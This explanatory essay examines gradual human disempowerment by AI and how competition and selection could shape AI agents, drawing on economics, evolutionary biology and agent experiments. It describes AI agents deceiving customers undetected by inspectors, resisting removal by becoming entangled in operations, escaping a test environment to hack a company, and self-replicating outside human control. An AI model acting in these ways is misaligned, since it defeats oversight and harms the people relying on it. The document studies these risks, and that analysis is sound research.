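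Human owners would have little time to react. If they took a week to move their money after worrying news, the fast minds would experience 19 years in that time. The retired emulations that Hanson counts as allies might be slower still. To one running at a thousandth of human speed, a calendar year feels like about nine hours, and Slate Star Codex jokes that somebody will bomb its data centre a couple of subjective minutes into its retirement. Both groups would need fast agents to watch over their property. They would also benefit from a rule delaying any change to property law by a calendar year, as long as fast legislators kept it.

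## What happens to governments and culture that no longer need human work

Legislators might not keep a law that protects slow owners if they stopped caring what people want. Today they have practical reasons to care, because governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. If machines did everything better, institutions could keep their names and procedures but stop serving people. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument to machine learning researchers.

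The scenario involves no sudden jump in what AI can do, and people might even live comfortably. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to restore it. Losing influence isn't enough to make disempowerment permanent, since an occupied country has little influence but may one day regain its independence.

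### What institutions need people for

A hospital that needs nurses has to offer pay and conditions they will accept, and they can strike if it doesn't. Once machines do the nursing, a strike no longer harms the hospital.

Governments depend on workers for tax revenue. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes raised about 84% of American federal revenue, most of it from wages. A government funded this way has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals even if it cares nothing for its citizens, because educated and healthy people earn more. If it taxed the profits of AI firms instead, neglecting schools wouldn't reduce its revenue.

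Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. In February 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on demonstrators in Petrograd mutinied and joined them, and the Tsar abdicated within days. Drones would carry out such an order unless their designers had built in a way to refuse it. Software that processed benefit claims or audited ministers would be just as unlikely to leak a document or deliberately delay work.

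People both create culture and consume it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people as artists and even as companions, so machines would produce more of the ideas people encounter. Cultures have also had to keep their members productive, because a sect that persuaded everyone to stop farming would starve. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of mostly critical notes on their paper, accepts this point. If machines grew the food, such a sect could spread, and so could beliefs that do people more serious harm.

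Losing influence in one of these areas makes people more likely to lose it in the others. Suppose voters tax AI firms to subsidise human jobs. The firms that use the most AI grow fastest, so they can spend more on campaigns against the tax and on advertising that presents human work as wasteful. If they win, more jobs disappear, the government collects less from workers and relies more on the same firms, and the next dispute is easier for those firms to win. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could simply use the state to protect their place in the economy. How quickly this would happen depends on how much influence people lose at each step, which nobody has measured.

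### How workers won the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a well-known explanation of why rulers ever shared power. In the simplest version of their model, the rich receive a fraction θ of national income and the poor receive the rest. A revolution would destroy a fraction μ and leave everything else to the poor, who therefore gain from it if

1 − μ > 1 − θ, which means θ > μ.

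Suppose total income is 100, the rich receive 60, and a revolution would destroy half of the total. The poor could raise their income from 40 to 50 by revolting and taking everything left. The rich would do better to offer them benefits worth 10, but the poor have no reason to believe the offer, because the rich can take the benefits back once the threat of revolt has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because it gives the poor control over future taxes.

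Automation would change this bargain in two ways. As wages become insignificant, θ approaches 1, so people without capital have more to gain from a revolution. But they are less able to carry one out. They can't strike, and Trammell and Patel note that a ruling elite with a robotic army may find it much easier to suppress revolts, because it needs no popular support. If the elite can put down every revolt, it has no reason to make concessions.

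Other scholars attribute democracy to parties that competed for new voters, or to elites that wanted better public services, rather than to fear of revolution. India introduced universal suffrage in 1950, when most of its people worked on farms, so a large industrial workforce wasn't essential. If these explanations are right, people have a better chance of keeping the vote after their work loses its value.

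### What oil states show

Some governments already live on income that depends little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil exporters. The "resource curse" hypothesis holds that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a parallel "intelligence curse", in which owners of capital in advanced economies could produce wealth just by renting AI workers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should tax AI by the token (the small unit of text that a language model processes) before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

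The evidence that resource wealth makes countries less democratic is mixed. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that governments with oil money tax people lightly, spend generously and pay for stronger security forces, so citizens demand less say in government and find it harder to get. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from 1800 onwards, and found in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that foreign companies had taken much of the profit until the 1970s. They found that after governments captured that profit, oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

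Even that finding is about dictatorships that survive, but much of the most advanced AI is being built in a country that already holds elections. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and is still one.

The Gulf monarchies are evidence against the claim that governments look after only the people whose work they need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, while citizens get subsidies and secure public jobs. These citizens are well off but have little power over their rulers, so the comparison gives more reason to worry about people losing influence than about their living standards. It is an imperfect guide to full automation, because no government has ever been able to do without people altogether. Oil states still need human engineers and soldiers, and they sell to economies that run on human work.

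### Whether loyal advisers would prevent it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states might neglect most citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power, since somebody would still own the capital and hold the top offices. If AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people in charge of it want, a president or the head of an AI company could ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser where things were heading, learn that he was about to lose control, and change course. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so only a few dozen people would have to agree. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and their advisers could help them reach agreements. Disempowerment would also happen slowly enough for people to study it and respond.

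The critic therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. After a couple of days on the question, the critic guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The critic makes a similar argument about culture. AI may write most of the songs and films, but as long as people have the money, their choices determine which ones sell. Some people will fall for addictive products, as some do now, but others will see them doing badly and copy those who are flourishing. That correction may be too slow, because it can take years to see that a neighbour's life has gone wrong, while a company can change an addictive product every day.

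Competitors can recognize a trap and still be stuck in it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, or they might start a new one in which each tries to commit to threats before its rivals do. The co-author isn't certain that loyal AI representatives would fail. That depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, which nobody has yet been able to test with advisers this capable.

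Governments have a mixed record of acting together on global threats. In 1987, they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. Governments have had an international scientific assessment of climate change since 1990, but annual carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since then. Advanced AI has few producers, as the ozone-destroying chemicals did, but giving up an economic or military lead could be a far greater sacrifice for a country than changing a refrigerant.

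The critical notes also describe a scenario in which everyone might lose. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so firms sell it. People who let their agents pursue the agents' own aims get ahead of their neighbours and come to believe that giving agents this freedom is right. Others still want truthful AI, but they start fewer AI businesses, so they control less and less. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected.

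On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, a reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for a concrete account of how shareholders and politicians would lose control. The reader asked why a candidate couldn't win by pointing out that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods. A co-author of the paper mostly agreed that human owners, politicians and consumers would be able to change course at first, but could still picture serious disempowerment, and expected the limits on AI rights to break down first.

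Good advice also helps only those who want it. Another participant proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that serves people's preferences can't supply wisdom they lack. Somebody who prefers not to question a cherished belief can have an AI that respects this preference, even if the result is disastrous. Someone replied, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that people who ignored good advice would lose influence, but those who followed it would keep theirs. If only 1% of people listened, humanity's control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but not to zero.

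Even people who do listen may become weaker by relying on an adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this possibility and measures a person's loss as

loss = V_alone − E[V_advised]

where V_alone is how well she could have met her original goals without the adviser, and E[V_advised] is how well she can expect to meet those same goals after dealing with it. Under the model's assumptions, her fallback gets worse as the adviser's influence grows, even if her goals never change. A parliament that had stopped employing human lawyers would be in a similar position, because it could no longer reject the adviser's draft and write its own.

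*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of language models for signs that people come away with distorted beliefs or make value judgements that aren't really their own. It distinguishes these cases from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which it doesn't test for.

### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel think people could keep democratic control after their work has lost its value. They write that power can come from being necessary for production, but also from being "sufficient for destruction". A disgruntled worker with a deadly virus, for example, could in principle demand $100,000 a year from the rich. They don't recommend blackmail, but they hope societies can give many people enough power to demand a say in laws and the use of resources, and too little to cripple the world. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product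 of work and which people started going to the gym to maintain when work no longer kept them fit.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the poor win the vote by threatening damage, supports part of this view. But citizens would still need to be able to make that threat after automation. Governments have good reason to keep viruses out of private hands, and Trammell and Patel don't specify a safer source of leverage. A state that gave its citizens a switch to shut down its robot factories would be taking a military risk that its rivals might refuse, so even a government that wanted to preserve democracy might hesitate to go first.

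Competition could also weaken a democracy's ability to tax. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should get easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and puts all her new investment in one after the other raises its taxes. If she earns 5% a year and reinvests everything, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the other after a little over eight years. If she earns 100% a year, it will take about seven months. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted enough capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Other governments could foresee this and still feel they had to cut their own taxes.

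### Whether people without work would keep their influence

Pensioners already have political influence without working. Since 2011, British governments have usually raised the state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Rich countries spend on average about 8% of their national income on public pensions. They haven't abolished pensions and invested the money to get ahead of their rivals, which suggests that competition between states isn't strong enough to eliminate everything unproductive. Supporting people could also take a much smaller share of income. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1% of its income would equal the whole world's income today.

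But pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners also vote in states that still need those workers. Supporting people may also hold back a fast economy much less than waiting for them to make decisions. To minds running at 1,000 times human speed, a six-week election campaign would last 115 subjective years. A state that paused policy decisions until the votes were counted could fall far behind one that let its machines continue without waiting.

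*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a company-like legal form for AI agents. It relies on politics to prevent human disempowerment, on the grounds that humans will keep the power to vote for representatives and regulate AI. That power protects humans only if votes continue to determine what governments do.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models how votes might stop mattering. Officials concentrate on visible crises, and the experts who could plan ahead leave or move to emergency work. This weakens the institution's judgement, so it hands more decisions to AI, which weakens its judgement further. Eventually, rebuilding the lost expertise would take more than any institution is willing to commit. Elections continue, but representatives approve recommendations they can't understand. In the simulation, human capacity becomes too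 low to recover in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and high-impact problems get a guaranteed minimum of attention. These figures depend on the assumption that neglect and delegation reinforce each other, so they aren't a forecast for any real government.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised to resist or redirect new technologies. He also argues that people would react to what they expected AI to do. Just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money, the belief that AI was about to transform society could cause a political upheaval before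 AI was capable of doing so. He calls this a social singularity.

His criticism makes a quiet, uninterrupted slide less plausible, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. He uses historical cases mainly to illustrate recurring patterns, and we can't infer from them how strong the opposition to AI would be. If voters forced their government to stop using AI, the country would still have neighbours that used it. If those neighbours grew faster or built better weapons, the voters might have to choose between reversing their decision and depending on another country's goodwill.

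## When selection acts on digital agents

Competition between firms and between countries affects which digital agents become common. Firms and governments run more copies of the agents that serve them well and fewer of the rest. After many rounds of this selection, the typical agent may have traits that nobody planned.

### The three conditions for selection

According to the geneticist Richard Lewontin, selection requires that the members of a population differ, that later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and that some variants multiply faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes or living things, and Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will meet all three.

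Digital agents vary because developers fine-tune one model into many versions and customers add their own instructions. Hendrycks expects some firms to tell their agents never to break the law, and less scrupulous firms to tell theirs not to get caught breaking it.

Digital agents inherit traits through copying, which is almost perfect for software. Perfect copying alone would produce no variation for selection to act on. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginal examples of natural selection for this reason. Traits can also pass between agents without direct copying, because developers who train a new model from scratch usually reuse the designs, data and methods that worked last time.

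Owners copy some agents more than others because those agents are more profitable. If one bookkeeping agent earns $3 for every dollar spent on computing and another earns $1.50, their owner will rent more hardware for the first and may stop running the second.

Selection may not require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* offers simulations as a proof of concept that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce. The thrifty digital funds in an earlier example slowly overtook human owners by growing faster, and didn't need to copy themselves.

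### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average of any trait:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is the value of the trait in one agent, z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. An agent's w is the number of agents it contributes to the next round, counting itself if it is still running, and w̄ is the average of w.

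Cov(w, z) is the covariance between copying and the trait, which is the average of w · z minus w̄ · z̄. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. In the last term, Δz is the difference between an agent's trait and the average trait of its copies, and E is the average over the whole population. The last term is zero if copying is exact.

Suppose half the agents in a population put a tenth of their resources into pursuits that earn nothing, such as composing music that nobody buys. They multiply by 1.8 per round and the others by 2.0. Let z be 1 for an agent with such pursuits and 0 for one without, so that z̄ is the share of agents that have them. The average agent leaves 1.9 agents, and the covariance is

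0.5 × 1.8 − 1.9 × 0.5 = −0.05

With exact copying, the share changes by −0.05 / 1.9, or −2.6 percentage points, and falls from 50% to 47.4%.

In every later round, the ratio of musical agents to the rest shrinks by another tenth. Their share reaches 10% after about 21 rounds and 1% after

ln 99 / (−ln 0.9) ≈ 44 rounds.

At one round a month, this takes less than four years. The table shows how the time depends on the cost of the pursuits and the length of a round.

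| Resources spent on the pursuits | Rounds until the share falls from 50% to 1% | Time at one round a month | Time at one round a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 457 | 38 years | 15 months |
| 10% | 44 | 3.7 years | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 7 | 7 months | 1 week |

No economy has the hardware for 44 doublings, which would multiply a population about 18 trillion times. But the shares depend only on the ratio between 1.8 and 2.0, so they change in the same way if the total number of agents is fixed. The number of musical agents, however, depends heavily on whether the total is fixed. With unlimited hardware, they would make up only 1% of the population after 44 rounds, but there would be about 170 billion times as many of them as at the start. In a population fixed at a million, their number would fall from 500,000 to 10,000.

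Editing can cancel the effect of selection. Suppose that in every round, developers give the musical pursuits to 5% of the agents that would otherwise lack them. The last term of the equation is then 0.5 × 2.0 × 0.05 = 0.05, which exactly offsets the covariance, so the share of agents with musical pursuits stays at half indefinitely. The population multiplies by 1.9 per round, when it could multiply by 2.0. The developers can sustain this slower growth as long as nobody with a faster-growing population takes their customers or hardware.

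### How markets spread behaviour that nobody intended

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explained how competition can produce a pattern that no participant chose. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be. If the stations moved to another road, the traffic would move too, even though no driver had changed course.

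Alchian argued that firms can't deliberately maximise profit, because they don't know how their decisions will turn out. Firms that make a profit survive, whether through foresight or luck, and other firms imitate them. An economist can therefore predict which kinds of behaviour will become common without knowing what anyone was trying to do.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 sales agents and divides its hardware among them every week in proportion to the previous week's sales. A hundred of the agents happen to exaggerate a little, which brings in 5% more sales for the same hardware. After about 90 weeks, those agents will have 90% of the hardware. The managers never asked for dishonesty and may believe they have been rewarding good salesmanship.

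### Hendrycks on selfish agents

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks this sort of competition will shape the most influential AI agents and make them selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which lets the mother mate again sooner. A gene that made a male care for every cub would have fewer carriers in the next generation, so it wouldn't last.

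He applies the same reasoning to two agents, one that is easy to switch off and one so entangled in a company's daily operations that removing it would be expensive. The second is more likely to be running next year, even if neither wants to survive. He expects competition to favour agents that seem more useful than they are, that acquire resources and influence, and that have weaker moral constraints. An agent that can break the law when it won't get caught has options beyond those of a law-abiding agent.

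He argues that good developers wouldn't solve the problem, because others would build less scrupulous agents that outcompete theirs. He also thinks there wouldn't be much time to react, because selection works over generations, and millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, so an honest and obedient bookkeeping program could count as selfish. His argument that agents will spread at the expense of human workers is therefore much stronger than his argument that they will lie and seek power. The second argument depends on whether lying and seeking power help an agent to multiply, which depends on who decides which agents to copy.

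### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses one meaning of natural selection in his first step and another in his conclusion. Lewontin's conditions cover a farmer breeding sheep as well as wolves competing in a forest. Selfishness is a typical result only when selection is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight chooses which variants reproduce. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave unequal numbers of offspring, so they meet all three conditions. But people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and often kill dogs that attack humans, so selection has made dogs less aggressive.

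Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, while AI systems are fully domesticated. People at OpenAI chose to build GPT-5 and decided what it should be like, whereas natural selection would have required GPT-4 to compete in the wild and copy itself with small changes. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could deliberately build dangerous AI weapons.

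Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain how selfishness evolves in digital agents. An intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish aims from them, but it would have to be selfish already to do this. A Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

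The company with the sales agents suggests a possible reason. If inspectors catch and delete one in twenty of the exaggerating agents every week, the deletions outweigh the 5% advantage in sales and exaggeration stops spreading. But suppose one of the 1,000 agents exaggerates in a way that inspectors can't detect. Its descendants still gain 5% a week, and after about 187 weeks they have 90% of the hardware. The inspections delay the result by less than two years. No agent in this example wants to deceive anyone or knows that inspectors exist. The example assumes that this exaggeration never comes to light, though a customer's complaint might expose it.

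### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two biologists and an AI researcher) published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which agents spread by their own success in an open environment. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among the very simple programs that researchers have let compete. They think several current techniques are pushing AI towards the ecosystem scenario.

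They also think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Farmers select for traits like coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't make a cow harder to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that allows humans to control other animals. Boudry quotes their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In his view, a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

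Chess programs are weak evidence for this, because they can only play chess. An agent that manages a company's accounts, negotiates with suppliers and writes software has abilities that would also help it evade its managers. Boudry is right that an agent can be able to evade control without having a reason to, but the agent that was hard to remove didn't need such a reason.

Another dispute is about how many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its parameters, so hobbyists, customers and criminals all influence which versions spread. Müller and his co-authors say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for docility, and then an online platform may select the same model's descendants for holding users' attention or getting past filters. Boudry compares this to the history of crops and dogs, which thousands of breeders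 shaped without any central plan. He argues that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish. But if most breeders want whatever makes money, their tastes may not differ much, and they could all select for the same traits.

In July 2026, PNAS published a short letter by Boudry with a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they say that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can only judge a complex AI by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. A million copies each doing a thousand tasks a day would then produce about a thousand disasters daily.

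In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may have to judge AI by its behaviour. He points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. But developers can release a million identical copies of an AI, so a flaw they miss could do damage everywhere at once, which a flaw in one dog could not.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI system able to deceive people, whatever the origin of that ability, gains leverage over them and might use it to obtain the means to copy itself. Boudry thinks present language models only appear to deceive, much as they can appear to be in love. When a moth has false eyes on its wings, the future of its genes depends on whether it fools birds, but he thinks a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

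This is probably too strong. Companies keep and build on the models that customers like, so a model that convinces customers it has done good work is more likely to have successors resembling it. The effect may be small, and developers can retrain a model when they catch it lying, as Boudry says they do. But a model's success at misleading people can still affect whether it survives, even if the model itself has nothing at stake.

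It is unclear how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they don't claim that this ability evolved. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed to a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such escapes would start natural selection only if the agents best at escaping left more successors, and those successors inherited the traits that had helped. One break-in doesn't establish that, but it weakens the claim that AI is completely domesticated, because people can't fully control the reproduction of agents they can't reliably contain.

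All of them agree that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, also by Boudry, says that it depends entirely on these. Müller and his co-authors want control over reproduction to be absolute and complete, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Both sides also accept that feral agents (domesticated ones that have begun reproducing without human control) would be very hard to eliminate, because each attempt would spare the agents best at evading it, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria.

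Boudry doesn't think this would be catastrophic, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and computer viruses have fought antivirus software for decades without a catastrophe. He expects tame AI to hunt down feral AI. But a parasite that kills its host loses its home, whereas feral agents would need people only as long as people kept the agents' computers and electricity running. The comparison with computer viruses is better, although most viruses can't invent new methods of attack. And since tame AI would have to keep up with feral AI, its owners might also have to select it for speed and independence.

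### Whether a firm choosing agents for profit is a breeder

A company that copies whichever agents earned the most last quarter doesn't fit neatly into either scenario. Humans make the copies, so the agents are domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition. But the managers select for profit, which depends on customers, rivals and regulators they don't control. These managers may not know which trait they are making more common, like the managers who thought they were rewarding salesmanship.

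Firms are also under selection. Suppose some firms refuse to copy agents that mislead customers, and this lowers their growth factor from 2.0 to 1.8 per round. As with the musical agents, these numbers would take the careful firms from half the industry to 1% in about 44 rounds. Each firm would have a breeder's full control over its own agents, but the industry as a whole would behave like an ecosystem.

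Boudry and Friederich give two examples in which competition made a dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers avoid those that crash. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards. In both industries, regulation applied to careful and careless firms alike.

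These examples show that profit can favour safety, but only when somebody notices the harm and the firm that caused it loses money as a result. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a customer whose agent quietly steers him towards a worse insurance policy may never find out, and the firm that sold the agent keeps the money. Boudry cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed AI companies towards better alignment tools and that models now score higher on alignment tests. That is encouraging, but higher scores mean little if the tests miss the failures that matter.

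Even if firms act as breeders of digital agents, what they breed may be bad for their customers. Boudry mentions tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, and he attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. He may be right, but smokers still got cancer. For people affected by digital agents, whether the humans in charge could reject a profitable agent and stay in business may matter more than whether the harm was intended.

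Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, replace the choice between two scenarios with five properties that an auditor could check. Agents must be able to create new instances of themselves. Their prompts, memories, tools or code must persist from one instance to the next. Something must introduce changes, and some pressure must favour certain changes over others. The agents must also have access to an outside environment, for example through a web browser or rented computers. Rana and Singh count market performance as a selection pressure, so a fleet of commercial agents could have all five properties even if no agent had escaped. A population that passes their test can evolve, but it might do so in a direction people like.

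### If humans and AI were selected together

So far, selection has acted on agents or on the firms that run them. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) suggests that humans and AI could come to depend on each other so heavily that selection acts on them as one unit. Similar transitions have happened before in the history of life. Genes that once replicated separately joined into chromosomes, and single cells formed bodies in which most cells stopped reproducing on their own.

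The unit has to reproduce as a whole, with offspring that resemble their parents. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a simple way to arrange this. Children already inherit their parents' genes. If each child also received an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, families with a successful combination of person and AI could pass on both. This would be slow, because at about 27 years per human generation, 44 rounds of selection would take nearly 1,200 years.

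Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, observes that firms vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. A founder who leaves to start a rival takes only some of the firm's knowledge along. If AI systems held a firm's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy those systems to another city and recruit new people to work with them. The new firm would resemble its parent closely enough for selection to act on whole firms. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep employees according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

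He compares the possible result to the origin of complex cells, which began as a partnership between two microbes. The descendants of one became the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The descendants of the other became mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the partner that started the association will be in charge, so humans could end up in the mitochondria's position even though they built the AI.

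All of this is speculative, as Rainey says, and no firm yet reproduces in the way he describes. His comparison may also be too optimistic about humans' future. Cells have kept their mitochondria for more than a billion years because they need the energy mitochondria supply. If machines did every job better and more cheaply than people, a firm that copied its AI and recruited nobody would grow faster than one that kept its human members.

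## What experiments with competing AI agents have found

People who disagree about what competition does to AI agents have relied mostly on comparisons with dogs, lions and firms. Since 2024, researchers have also run small competitions between agents, but these experiments involve three different processes. Under selection, each agent stays the same and only the mix of agents changes. Under self-revision, an agent keeps running and rewrites its own instructions after seeing how it did. Training changes the model itself, and therefore every agent that runs on it. Unlike selection, self-revision needs an agent that can work out which behavior succeeds, and training needs a developer, who could also decide to stop.

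### Selection in a market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested selection on its own. Each market had 20 agents that ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero. To make the replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of its prompt.

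Nobody told the agents how payment worked or that they could go bankrupt. They got no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either, so no agent could have schemed to survive.

The researchers ran ten markets under each of three sets of rules. Under the first, they fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and let them use tokens for free. Under the second, they charged agents one unit for every token they wrote, with no penalty for wrong answers. Under the third, a neutral condition, they used no money and each round replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen ones.

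| Rule | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 1 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging agents for tokens made them use fewer. It also made nine out of ten of their answers wrong, even though wrong answers paid the same as right ones.

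Claude solves these problems more reliably when it writes out its working, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Biologists call traits that vary together because they share a cause correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other. Breeders who selected chickens for fast growth also got birds with bad legs. In the token market, the Price equation's covariance between copying and accuracy was negative because the accurate agents used more tokens and went bankrupt.

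The surviving prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what spread. In the token market, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Where wrong answers cost money, they included "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the ten token markets, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

The researchers included the neutral condition to detect bias in the rewriting. If Claude tends to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them, accuracy will rise without any selection. This may have happened, since accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant after correcting for 12 tests, but it is large enough that 67% is a better benchmark than 37%. Against that benchmark, selection explains only about half of the improvement in the accuracy market,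 and it left accuracy in the token market 57 points lower. Both differences from the neutral condition are statistically significant.

The experiment shows that selection can spread a harmful trait quickly. Boudry expected that a drive to dominate would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, but here accuracy collapsed while the population replaced itself about two and a half times. However, the trait that spread was brevity, and Claude could already answer briefly if a prompt told it to. Selection might take far longer to produce a behaviour that rewriting the prompt can't bring out.

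The token market also had customers who never checked the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where somebody does, and they suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens. Their final averages give a rough idea of what to expect. If customers paid P units for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the careful agents would do better than the silent ones only if

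0.94 · P − 443 > 0.10 · P − 160, which means P > 337.

Even if every answer were checked, the silent agents would still lose less money at the experiment's price of 100. Checking would protect accuracy only if customers valued a right answer enough to pay for the working needed to reach it.

### When agents know what they are competing for

An earlier experiment combined selection with agents that wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent began with 10 units. In every round, half the agents decided how much to give to a partner, who received double that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does best by keeping its units while others give. Donors could see some of their partner's recent history. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived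 into the next generation, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

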